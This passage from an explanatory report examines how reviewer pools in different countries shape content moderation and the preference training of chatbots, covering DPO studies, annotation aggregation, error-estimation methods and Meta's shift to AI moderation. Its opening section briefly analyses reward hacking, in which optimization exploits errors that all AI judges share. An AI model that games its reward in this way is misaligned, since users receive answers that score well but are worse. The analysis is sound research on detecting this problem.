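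A company could train a separate reward model for each pool and average their scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze such averages for AI judges, but the mathematics would also apply here. If J judges have errors of the same variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

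The average score from ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 is only as reliable as the average from 2.7 independent judges. An error that raises the scores of all answers to a prompt equally does no harm, because it doesn't affect which answer wins. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the judges share about one kind of answer, and optimization can exploit it.

Afrin and Shihab also derive an upper bound on how much quality the user can lose when the company picks the highest-scoring of K answers. If extreme errors are rare, the bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of K, so going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises it by a factor of only 1.7.

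Comparing reviewers' scores can't reveal an error they all share. If reviewers in every pool overrate answers that sound confident, the reward models trained on their choices will give similar scores, and the company can discover the problem only by checking the answers against an outside measure of quality.

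## What happens to models trained on different reviewers' judgments?

Models trained on different groups' judgments behave differently, but the differences in the main experiments are small, and chance could explain part of them. Lee and colleagues trained classifiers on different countries' labels. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on different demographic groups' ratings. Neither study trained chatbots on different countries' ratings, so the evidence is weakest on the question that matters most to a company with offices in several countries.

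### Classifiers trained on one country's labels

Reviewers in all five CREHate countries labeled the same posts, which allows a clean comparison. Lee and colleagues trained each of seven small language models, of a kind researchers often use to sort text, separately on each country's majority labels. They used 70% of the posts for training and kept 15%, or about 237 posts, for the final test.

Two versions of a classifier, each trained on a different country's labels, disagreed on an average of 17.9% of the test posts, or roughly 42 posts. The countries' labels differ on about 21% of posts, so the classifiers disagreed almost as often as the labels they were trained on.

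Some of that disagreement comes from the classifiers' own mistakes rather than from cultural differences. One British post asks how many immigrants will go back home. The version trained on American labels passed it, and the other four versions flagged it as hateful. But reviewers in Singapore and South Africa had labeled the post acceptable, so two of those four versions failed to match the judgment of their own country's reviewers.

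Mistakes like this were common. The single-country versions averaged only about 69 out of 100 on macro-F1, a score that falls with both missed hateful posts and false alarms. With just 1,100 training posts, the results also depend on chance, such as the order of the posts in training. Two versions trained on identical labels would also label some posts differently, and Lee and colleagues report no such comparison. The versions agreed less on posts with local content (76.4%) than on the older, mostly North American posts (85.7%), which suggests that country had some effect, though local posts may simply be harder to learn.

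Lee and colleagues also trained single classifiers on all five countries' labels. They put a marker for one country at the start of each post, and the classifier had to predict that country's label. Something similar happens unintentionally when a company routes content by language and the model learns a separate standard for each office.

The marked classifiers scored 2.6 points higher on average than the single-country versions. Scores rose in 28 of the 35 combinations of model and country, by up to 8.2 points, and fell in the other seven, by up to 4.6 points. Predictions of Singapore's labels improved most, by 4.3 points on average, and predictions of South Africa's hardly improved.

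These gains may not come from the marker. A classifier trained with the marker learns from five times as many labels, and because the countries agree about most posts, the extra labels help average out the noise in each country's five votes. A classifier trained on all the labels without the marker would show how much the marker adds, but Lee and colleagues don't report one.

### Chatbots trained on different groups' ratings

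Ali and colleagues ran a similar experiment with models that write answers. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Participants scored each answer from 1 to 5 for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with 5,475 for each quality. The chatbot had no safety filter and was sometimes told to answer as, for example, someone who believes in patriarchy.

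The researchers then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. The developer supplies pairs of answers and marks the one with the better rating. The penalty for each pair is

−log [1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))]

where s₁ is how much the log-probability of the better-rated answer has risen since training began, and s₂ is the same for the other answer. This is the Bradley–Terry penalty again, with the chatbot's own probabilities in place of a reward model's scores. Training reduces it by making the better-rated answer more likely relative to the other.

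Finally, another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware (1) or not (0). The table shows the average differences across the seven models.

| Groups compared | Quality | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
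| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences are statistically significant. Training on liberal instead of conservative feedback meant that GPT-4o-mini counted about five more answers in every hundred as emotionally aware.

In each case, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. Women gave higher toxicity ratings than men did. Liberals rated emotional awareness lower than conservatives did, and White participants rated it lower than Black participants did. This pattern suggests, but does not establish, that strict reviewers train well-behaved chatbots.

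In theory, a uniform difference in strictness can't explain the result, because DPO uses only which of two answers got the better rating, so the difference cancels out. The groups may have ranked some answers differently, which would be item-by-pool disagreement. Or the lenient groups may have given many answers the top rating, and DPO can't learn from the resulting ties.

Chance is a third possibility, and a more serious one than the significance tests suggest. All seven models learned from the same people. If the women who signed up happened to have unusual views, all seven models would shift together, so their agreement is weak evidence about women in general. The sample of Black participants was especially small, with 138 people and at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

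A simple check would be to split the women at random into two halves and train a model on each half's judgments. If those two models also differed by about 0.03, the 0.035 difference between the women's and men's models would be very little evidence of a gender effect.

The models were also weak by current standards. All seven were versions their makers describe as "uncensored" or similar, and two scored no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A large commercial model that has already had safety training might change less, or differently, when trained on a few thousand ratings.

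### Germany and the United States

Ali and colleagues compared German and American ratings, but they didn't train a separate model on each country's ratings. In their supplement, they compare Germans' and Americans' odds of giving a higher rating, adjusting for gender, age, politics and ethnicity.

| Quality | Germans' odds relative to Americans' | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.93 | 0.33 |
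| Helpfulness | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Sensitivity | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Stereotypical bias | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Emotional awareness | 1.08 | 0.33 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but they could still be large enough to matter. For toxicity, the published figures imply that the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 1.07. The ratio for men relative to women was 0.82, so the national difference could be as large as the gender difference that accompanied a measurable change in the models.

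The regression also has just one term for country, so it would miss items that Germans and Americans rank differently. Germany and the United States are both rich Western countries, and the gap between reviewers in Manila and Warsaw could easily be wider.

### Scores from another AI model

The training results depend on GPT-4o-mini's scores. Two human experts checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with 85% of them on average. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 75% to 95%. The 85% figure is also not corrected for chance agreement.

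Random scoring errors would make the differences look smaller than they are. If GPT-4o-mini misclassified 15% of the answers that show emotional awareness and 15% of those that don't, every measured difference in emotional awareness would be 70% of its true size. A real difference of 0.07 would then appear as 0.049.

A bigger problem is that GPT-4o-mini's scores may reflect some groups' standards of emotional awareness more closely than others'. If they match the views of liberal participants, the model trained on liberal feedback would score higher even if conservatives found the conservative-trained model just as considerate. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that the models differ, but poor evidence that one is better. Testing that would require people from both groups to rate both models' answers.

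### Keeping, averaging or discarding disagreement

Ali and colleagues also tested the effect of combining the same ratings in different ways. Each answer had about three raters on average, and raters disagreed on 85% of the answers. The table shows how much each aggregation rule reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models. The label counts are approximate and are derived from the published totals.

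| Aggregation rule | Labels available | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Pick one rating at random | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using the majority vote and about six times as much as requiring full consensus, which suggests that disagreement between reviewers contains useful information.

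But the rules produced different amounts of training data. Full consensus discarded about 85% of the answers, so its poor result may have nothing to do with disagreement. A fair test would compare the 260 unanimous answers with 260 answers chosen at random. Keeping every rating also gave the models three times as many labels as majority vote did.

The most informative comparison is between averaging and majority vote, which both leave one label per answer. Averaging did much better than majority vote, and nearly as well as keeping all the labels. An average also hides disagreement, because a 3 could come from three people who all chose 3 or from a 1, a 3 and a 5, so training evidently didn't require a record of who disagreed.

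Majority vote probably did hardly better than picking one person's rating because ties are frequent with two or three raters and five possible ratings. If three people rate an answer's toxicity as 1, 2 and 5, no rating has a majority, so the rule picks one of the three at random, labeling a mostly harmless answer extremely toxic a third of the time. The average is 2.7, which rounds to 3. A company that asks nine reviewers a yes-or-no question never has a tie, so it shouldn't expect to gain 53% by replacing majority vote.

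Even so, the aggregation rule affected the models more than the reviewers' gender did. Switching from majority vote to averaging changed toxicity by 0.071, twice the difference between the women's and men's models.

Training on finer rating scales also reduced toxicity more, by 0.242 with the full five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. The researchers made the coarser scales by merging categories, which creates more ties. They also dropped all neutral ratings from the two-point version, so the amount of data again differed.

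The training method had an even larger effect. When the researchers trained models on both toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO cut toxicity by 0.159. GRPO, in which the chatbot writes several answers and learns to favor those that score above their average, cut it by only 0.020. The gap between the methods is about four times the gap between the women's and men's models. Two offices with identical reviewers could therefore produce quite different chatbots if their engineers chose different training methods.

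Training on ratings of emotional awareness alone also cut toxicity, by about 0.146. Apparently the models learned much the same thing from both sets of ratings, perhaps to avoid the most appalling answers. People in all groups presumably agree about those answers, which may be why the differences between the groups' models were small. When reviewers compare two polite answers from a modern chatbot, the things they could agree about are less obvious.

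### When reviewers see only similar answers

Two reviewer pools with opposite values can train nearly identical chatbots if the answers they compare are too much alike. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. One pool would prefer an answer that mentions the comfort of faith, and the other would prefer a secular one. If every answer they compare is secular, neither pool can express this preference, and the company will see no difference between the pools.

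In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens. They used the same map of values as Saakyan and colleagues, with one axis from traditional to secular and another from survival to self-expression. They replaced human reviewers with a judge based on GPT-4o that always picked the answer closer to one chosen end of an axis, which gave them four simulated pools with perfectly consistent preferences.

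Each simulated pool judged three collections of answers to the same prompts:

- answers that one Llama model wrote independently of each other
- answers from 21 different models
- sets of four that the Llama model wrote together, after an instruction to represent diverse values

The researchers then tried to train two Llama models toward each pool's values, using four different methods. Every method failed with the first two collections. The same judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only about half the time, as would be expected if the training had no effect. With the third collection, the methods that adjust the model itself raised this share to around 70–90%.

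The first two collections failed because they lacked variety. When the researchers sampled four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained one with traditional values. Asking for diverse answers raised this to 60%.

No real pool is as single-minded as these simulated ones, so the 70–90% figure probably exaggerates the effect of a change of country. The judge also makes mistakes, agreeing with hand labels on 86% of comparisons for the first axis and 78% for the second. But the same judge labeled all three collections, so its errors are unlikely to explain why only the third worked.

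If a company trains one chatbot on the Warsaw reviewers' choices and another on the Manila reviewers' choices, the two may turn out alike because the offices share a standard, or because the reviewers never saw answers they would disagree about. The company can easily mistake one explanation for the other. In the second case, the Manila chatbot could still start to differ later, when a new version of the model writes more varied answers for the Manila reviewers to choose from.

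### The dispute over "delve"

The best-known claim that reviewers' regional habits changed a chatbot concerns the word "delve". In scientific abstracts, "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024, according to *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). In April 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that the word came from the cheap labor companies had hired in Africa to train their chatbots. He wrote that "delve" is much more frequent in Nigerian business English than in British or American English.

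Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, disputes this with figures from a large collection of online news. "Delve into" is most frequent in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, rather than in Nigerian or Ghanaian English.

This weakens Hern's claim but doesn't refute it. The claim only requires Nigeria to rank above England and the United States, and Ugwuanyi doesn't give figures for either. News articles may also differ from business writing. Frequent use in India would fit a broader version of the theory, since companies have hired many reviewers in Asia as well.

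But Ugwuanyi also writes that companies typically tell reviewers to reward correctness and consistency, which favors standard English over the reviewers' own dialects. If reviewers follow these instructions, their dialects should have little influence on the chatbot.

Word counts can't show what reviewers prefer, so Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, ran an experiment. They first asked two versions of a Llama model, one trained on human preferences and one not, to continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The preference-trained version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the other, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4. The two versions also differ in other training, so this comparison alone doesn't show that human preferences caused the difference.

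Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. The participants chose between two abstracts with the same content, one of which used many of the words the trained model favored. They preferred that version 52.4% of the time.

Such a slight preference could still have a large effect. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1. A chatbot that originally used both styles equally often would use the favored style 72% of the time at an optimization strength of λ = 10, and 95% of the time at λ = 30.

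However, it isn't clear that the preference is real. In their main test, Juzek and Ward treat all 4,039 choices as independent and find a highly significant result. But each person made about 19 choices, and all the choices came from the same 30 pairs. Their second analysis allows for this, but it tests whether the share differs from zero rather than from 50%, which is the relevant comparison. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the share only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. Chance alone could easily produce that difference.

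The experiment also provides little evidence about "delve" itself. Juzek and Ward removed all abstracts containing "delve" or 20 other words because people had begun to associate them with AI. Participants may have made the same association with "nuanced". When the word-heavy abstract contained it, they chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs.

The most important limitation for the regional theory is the lack of a comparison group from Britain or the United States, where people might have made the same choices. Juzek and Ward leave open whether the cause is the reviewers' age, location or dialect, or the task itself, since people who skim unfamiliar text may take impressive words as a sign of quality. If the task is the cause, hiring reviewers in London would cost the company more and produce the same chatbot.

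### What finished models reveal about their reviewers

Commercial chatbots fit some countries' views better than others, but this is weak evidence about reviewers, because outsiders don't know who the reviewers were. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) studied such unevenness. Ugwuanyi cites a study by Fleisig and colleagues from the same year that compared how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responded to ten varieties of English. Non-standard varieties drew 19% more stereotyping and 25% more demeaning content than standard American English.

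Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4's hate speech judgments matched American reviewers' labels on 80.6% of the posts in the CREHate dataset and Singaporean reviewers' labels on 74.7%. Noisier labels from Singapore don't fully explain the gap, because on posts where all five of a country's reviewers agreed, GPT-4 still matched 95% of the American labels and 87% of the Singaporean ones. When told to judge whether a post was hateful in Singapore, GPT-4 matched slightly fewer of the Singaporean labels (73.3%).

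Zhang and colleagues ran the largest comparison, surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers that reflected different values. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 leading AI models and scored their answers on the same two axes.

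People's preferences varied widely within every country, but in English all 21 models gave mostly secular, self-expressive answers, and their range covered only 41% of the people's scores. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some gave more traditional answers.

This result would be surprising if chatbots simply absorbed their reviewers' values. According to older figures that Lodoen and Orchard cite, half of OpenAI's crowd workers came from the Philippines or Bangladesh, where traditional values are common. The result may have depended more on the companies' guidelines, the text that the models learned from before any reviewer saw them, or the lack of variety in the answers. The survey can't separate these causes, and other companies' reviewers may have come from elsewhere.

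### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the reviewers' country and then measures how a chatbot behaves. The closest are Lee and colleagues, who compared countries but trained classifiers, and Ali and colleagues, who trained chatbots but compared demographic groups. Zhang and colleagues' training runs show how reviewer pools could affect a chatbot if their preferences were extreme. Juzek and Ward studied a single pool, and the surveys of finished models don't identify the reviewers.

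A direct test would work like this:

1. Collect answers that differ in ways the countries might disagree about, so that their reviewers have a chance to show it.
2. Recruit two separate pools in each country, and have all of them compare the same answers under the same guidelines.
3. Train copies of one chatbot on each pool's choices, with equal amounts of data, and repeat the training several times.
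4. Ask new people in each country to rate the chatbots' answers without knowing which pool trained which.

A second pool of reviewers in each country is essential for separating regional differences from ordinary variation. Suppose chatbots trained by reviewers in Manila and Warsaw give noticeably different answers to 12% of prompts. If two chatbots trained by separate pools in Manila differ on 10%, nearly all of the gap between the cities is ordinary variation. If the two Manila chatbots differ on 2%, most of the gap is due to the cities.

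Researchers could run a rough version without hiring new reviewers. Ali and colleagues' data include 525 people in Germany and 563 in the United States, with more than 2,600 toxicity ratings per country, far more than they had for their comparison of Black and White participants. Each group is large enough to split in half to check for chance differences. Zhang and colleagues have released 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries, with a record of who made each one. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, although that may leave only a few per country.

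Neither dataset comes from a company's own offices, where reviewers have long guidelines, daily quotas and trainers who correct them. A company that records which office each comparison came from could run the same test on its own data.

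## What makes dispersed reviewers more consistent, and what does it cost?

Detailed guidelines, training and discussion can all make reviewers more consistent, but the best evidence for these methods comes from single groups of people, so it is unclear how much they reduce differences between offices. Gold items and overlap items help a company find where its reviewers diverge, and statistical methods can correct some of their mistakes. Meta is replacing much of its human review with language models. This can remove differences between offices, but it can also spread one model's mistakes to every country.

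### Guidelines with decided examples

Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* describes how teams usually develop guidelines by trial and error. A team designs the task, writes the guidelines, has at least two people label a sample independently, and measures how well they agree. If agreement is too low, the team revises the guidelines and tries again. Once agreement is high enough, one person labels each remaining item.

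A company with several offices needs people from all of them to label the sample. If only Warsaw's reviewers take part, the team won't learn which rules confuse reviewers in Manila. The sample also has to resemble the real work, and Passonneau and Carpenter are surprised by how little attention researchers pay to this.

Guidelines can reduce threshold shifts by specifying how bad a post must be before it comes down. To reduce item-by-pool disagreement, they have to address the content that the offices dispute. Decided examples, which are real posts with the official ruling and the reason for it, help with this. A ban on "degrading content" leaves a joke about a religion to each reviewer's judgment. If the examples include a permitted joke about a religion's beliefs and a prohibited one about its followers, reviewers in both offices can decide most such cases the same way, whatever they think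 of the rule.

Detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement in an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, but the experiment didn't compare countries. CREHate's reviewers in five countries still disagreed after reading definitions and examples. A more hopeful sign is that the North African moderators followed a clear global rule when they approved images that their own culture considered immodest.

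Someone has to write the examples, translate them and replace them as slang changes. Reviewers also need time to use them. A moderator with 20 seconds per video can't search a 300-page document, so each new example helps less unless the company also relaxes its quotas.

### Training and calibration sessions

In a calibration session, reviewers judge the same items separately, compare their answers and learn the official ruling. This can correct threshold shifts and misread rules. Training can change the standard reviewers apply. After Meta improved its reviewer training and workflows, its estimate of how common nudity is on Instagram rose by about half, but that change doesn't show whether judgments across Meta's offices became more alike.

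Sessions that each office holds separately may not bring the offices' standards closer. Suppose the normalized cross-kappa is 0.8 and agreement within each office is 0.45, which gives a cross-kappa of 0.36. If separate sessions raise agreement within both offices to 0.60 and the normalized value stays at 0.8, cross-kappa rises to 0.48. The offices' standards are still as far apart as before, so the increase reflects less noise within each office rather than progress toward a common standard.

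Joint sessions that use the same examples are more likely to raise the normalized value, but they are harder to arrange across time zones and need a common language. A weekly one-hour session also takes 2.5% of each reviewer's 40-hour week, not counting the trainers' time.

### Gold items

Gold items are items with known answers that the company mixes into the ordinary work, and scoring reviewers on them is a cheap way to catch those who click at random or don't understand the task. Judging one person takes quite a lot of gold items, because a reviewer who gets 80 out of 100 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 72% to 88%. The share of gold items that break a rule also matters, since a reviewer who approves everything will score 95% if that share is only 5%.

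Gold items written in one office enforce that office's standard everywhere. Suppose the Warsaw office writes 100 gold items, and reviewers in Manila would sincerely answer 12 of them differently. A Manila reviewer who makes no careless errors scores 88%, while a Warsaw reviewer who makes eight scores 92%. If the company dismisses anyone who scores below 90%, it loses the careful reviewer and keeps the careless one. Over time, the Manila office will consist of people who agree with the Warsaw office or have learned to predict its answers.

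That may be what the company wants if the 12 items follow from a written rule that reviewers in Manila were misapplying. But if it hired them for their knowledge of local norms, it has filtered out that knowledge. A company can avoid this by testing for carelessness only with items on which all offices agree, and testing knowledge of the rules with separate items.

Wong and colleagues' more basic objection is that scoring people against gold items assumes every item has a correct answer, which is often unrealistic for subjective questions. They suggest comparing reviewers with a trusted group, such as experts or the researchers themselves, by having both groups label the same random sample.

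Suppose agreement is 0.70 among the experts and 0.40 among the reviewers, and the cross-kappa between the two groups is 0.50. The normalized cross-kappa is 0.94, so the groups have nearly the same standard. Wong and colleagues also mention dividing by the experts' agreement alone, which gives 0.71. By that measure, a reviewer is a much worse substitute for an expert than another expert is, because individual reviewers are so noisy. The 0.71 is more relevant to a company that has only one person review each item, and the 0.94 is more relevant to a company that averages many reviews.

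### Overlap items and an alarm

Overlap items are better than gold items for detecting differences between offices, because nobody has to decide in advance which office is right. The company sends the same items to at least two reviewers in each office and calculates the normalized cross-kappa. If the value falls below a chosen level, someone investigates.

The company should calculate the figure separately for each topic. In the three-city study of facial expressions, a single average would have hidden the dispute over contentment.

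One way to choose the alarm level is to split Warsaw's reviewers into random halves many times and calculate the normalized cross-kappa between the halves. Both halves apply the same standard, so the values should be near 1, and any variation is due to chance. If 95% of the values are above 0.9, for example, 0.9 is a reasonable alarm level for samples of that size.

The company can often tell what went wrong from the disputed items, though not from the alarm alone. If Manila removes everything that Warsaw removes and many more posts, Manila is stricter, and the company can recalibrate its reviewers. If each office removes posts that the other keeps, the company needs to read those posts and probably write a new rule.

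Having two offices review some of the same items costs little. If the company normally pays for one judgment per item and sends 1% of items to two reviewers in each office, it pays for about 3% more judgments. With ten offices the increase is 19%, because each shared item needs 20 judgments, so a large company might rotate which pair of offices shares items. Offices that work in different languages also need translations or bilingual reviewers.

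Overlap is especially useful when a company opens a new office. The new office could remove different posts at the same rate as the old one, so matching their removal rates is not enough. Wong and colleagues cite an attempt to extend ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, in which researchers chose new photos so that the proportion of yes and no votes matched the original. AI models were still 11–14% less accurate on the new photos, and other researchers later pointed out a bias in this selection method.

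### Discussion and a final adjudicator

Discussion works best when reviewers disagree because some of them know something the others don't, as in the Tigray study. The main drawback is the time it takes. If two people spend 30 seconds each judging a post and then discuss it for three minutes, the post takes seven minutes of paid work instead of one. The company can get more from each discussion by turning the outcome into a decided example, so that reviewers don't have to discuss the next similar post. Persuasive or senior people may also win arguments they should lose. When Manila's reviewers talk to headquarters, they could reluctantly agree even though their standards really differ.

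When discussion fails, a final adjudicator can decide, much as a lead partner does in an audit. This guarantees one answer per disputed item, but it can't correct mistakes that both reviewers make. Suppose two reviewers are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently. They are both right on 64% of items, disagree on 32%, and make the same mistake on the remaining 4%, which the adjudicator never sees.

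If the reviewers find the same items difficult, more errors get through. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators labeling names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names, so part of their agreement came from making the same mistakes.

Adjudication also takes a lot of time. If two reviewers judge 100,000 items and disagree on 32% of them, the adjudicator has 32,000 cases, which would take over 1,000 hours at two minutes each. A team of adjudicators could share the work, but then the company has to check whether they are consistent with each other, which it can do by having adjudicators from different regions rule on some of the same cases without seeing each other's decisions.

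### Estimating errors without an answer key

A company can also estimate how reliable its reviewers are without knowing any of the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for patient records, where doctors may record different answers for the same patient. For items that are either safe or unsafe, it works like this:

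1. Guess the answer for each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and calculate what share of items are unsafe, how often each reviewer catches unsafe items, and how often each one wrongly flags safe items.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each item is unsafe.
4. Recalculate the rates from the probabilities. An item with a 53% probability counts as 0.53 of an unsafe item and 0.47 of a safe one.
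5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. If π is the share of items that are unsafe, s is the share of unsafe items that a reviewer catches, and f is the share of safe items that the reviewer wrongly flags, then after one flag

P(unsafe) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 20% of items are unsafe. Reviewers in Pool A catch 90% of the unsafe items and wrongly flag 20% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 items, a Pool A reviewer flags 180 of the 200 unsafe ones and 160 of the 800 safe ones, so an item with one flag from Pool A has a 53% chance (180/340) of being unsafe. Reviewers in Pool B catch 60% of the unsafe items and wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones. A Pool B reviewer flags 120 unsafe items and 40 safe ones, so an item with one flag from Pool B has a 75% chance (120/160) of being unsafe.

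If one reviewer from each pool judges every item and their mistakes are independent, there are four possible outcomes.

| Pool A | Pool B | Items | Unsafe items | Probability of unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | 116 | 108 | 93% |
| Flags | Passes | 224 | 72 | 32% |
| Passes | Flags | 44 | 12 | 27% |
| Passes | Passes | 616 | 8 | 1% |

In step 4, Pool A's catch rate is (108 + 72) / 200, or 90%, the same as before. The other rates don't change either, so the algorithm stops.

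The method can overrule a majority. In an example by Passonneau and Carpenter, two annotators choose one category and a third annotator chooses another. Because the majority's category is rare and the third annotator is more reliable, the majority has only an 11% chance of being right. The method also gives no weight to people who click at random, and it makes good use of reviewers who are biased in a predictable way.

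When Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to crowdsourced labels for the meanings of 45 words, they got confident answers for most items, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. Collecting the crowdsourced labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. But *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019), a study of items with many labels each, found that a simple majority vote beat most such models on many real datasets, though models of individual workers' errors are effective when there are few labels per item or the labels are poor.

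### When both pools have a defensible standard

With only two reviewers, the method can't determine who is right. Several sets of error rates fit the counts in the table above exactly.

| Assumption | Unsafe items | A catches | A wrongly flags | B catches | B wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both make mistakes, as above | 20% | 90% | 20% | 60% | 5% |
| B is always right | 16% | 73% | 27% | 100% | 0% |
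| A is always right | 34% | 100% | 0% | 34% | 7% |

Choosing between them requires extra information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models to label code comments and started the algorithm from 400 human labels. A company that did the same with labels from Warsaw would be favoring Warsaw's standard, as with gold items.

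Adding reviewers would solve the problem if they made mistakes independently. *SURF* (2020), which adapts the method to learn from software users' corrections, explicitly assumes that people's labels do not depend on each other or on the particular item. Reviewers who share a standard violate this assumption, because they all differ from the other pool on the same items.

Suppose three reviewers in Warsaw and two in Manila judge the same 1,000 comments, and nobody makes a careless mistake. All five consider 100 comments unsafe and 800 safe. The other 100 are jokes about religion, which Manila's reviewers consider unsafe and Warsaw's consider safe. The majority vote labels the jokes safe, so the algorithm estimates that Warsaw's reviewers make no errors and that Manila's wrongly flag 100 of the 900 safe comments, or 11%. The estimates then stop changing, and the algorithm gives each joke a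 nearly 100% probability of being safe.

If the company moves one of the five jobs from Warsaw to Manila, the majority changes. According to the algorithm, it is now practically certain that every joke is unsafe and that Warsaw's reviewers miss half of the unsafe comments, even though no reviewer has changed their mind. More comments of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model allows only one true answer per item and so can't represent two standards.

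The method is better justified when a question has a correct answer, such as which organ a tissue sample came from, than when the answer may depend on the reader, such as whether a joke is offensive. *BayesPath* (2026) used an adapted version with an AI system that identifies organs from tissue slides. The algorithm identified the system's main mistakes, such as labeling heart as muscle, without access to the correct answers.

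A company can still use the method within each pool, estimating Warsaw's answer from Warsaw's reviewers and Manila's from Manila's. This removes some individual noise from both estimates. The remaining differences between the pools are easier to see, and a person can decide what to do about them.

### CLARA at Facebook

Facebook has used a system based on the same ideas, described in *CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020). The system estimates each reviewer's error rates, the true label of each item and the overall rate of violations. It can also use scores from machine-learning models, which it treats as additional reviewers.

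CLARA's main practical advantage is that it shows when another review is worthwhile. Facebook requested more reviews only if CLARA's confidence was too low, which saved up to 20% of reviews compared with majority vote, according to the team's post *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation* (2020). An accompanying chart shows higher accuracy than random sampling for the same number of labels, but it is based on simulated answers and mistakes.

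Such a system can become overconfident if the extra opinions come from the same office. With the error rates from earlier, one flag from Pool A means a 53% chance that an item is unsafe. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, two flags raise it to 84% and three to 96%. But if the whole pool misunderstands the same phrase, the second and third reviewers will repeat the first one's mistake, and the true probability stays close to 53%. The company would then stop asking for reviews while it still needed one from another office.

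A related problem the Facebook team noticed was that reviewers' mistakes were often correlated with an item's difficulty. The team was working on a version that took difficulty into account. That would help with items everyone finds hard, but wouldn't by itself distinguish a hard item from one on which two offices have different standards.

### Meta's shift to language models

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside vendors for content enforcement and more on advanced AI systems. Meta (2026) said the change would take several years and that people would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals of disabled accounts. The new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while Meta's earlier coverage was around 80 languages.

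By mid-2026, language models had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. For some types of content, Meta aimed to have AI handle 90% of moderation tasks by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources said the main purpose of the shift was to help pay for Meta's AI investments, but Meta denied this.

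In Meta's early tests on adult sexual solicitation, its AI systems caught twice as much violating content as its review teams and reduced the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. This is Meta's most impressive accuracy result, and the average improvement seems much smaller. Heise reports that in Meta's internal tests, language models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations.

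These claims depend on whose decisions count as correct. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that Meta compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only if it consistently performs better than the current methods. That is a sensible test of whether a system follows Meta's rules as those reviewers understand them. But Meta doesn't say where they work or how often they agree with each other. If most of them share one region's reading of a rule, a system that has learned that reading will score well, and reviewers elsewhere who read the rule differently will appear to make mistakes.

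Errors could also have risen in small languages despite the 13% figure. Suppose human reviewers make errors on 10% of posts in every language, while a model makes errors on 8.5% of posts in most languages but on 20% in small languages that account for 2% of the work. The model's overall error rate would be 8.7%, or 13% lower than the human rate, but speakers of those languages would see twice as many errors. Meta's announcements give no results by language or country, so outsiders can't tell whether this is happening.

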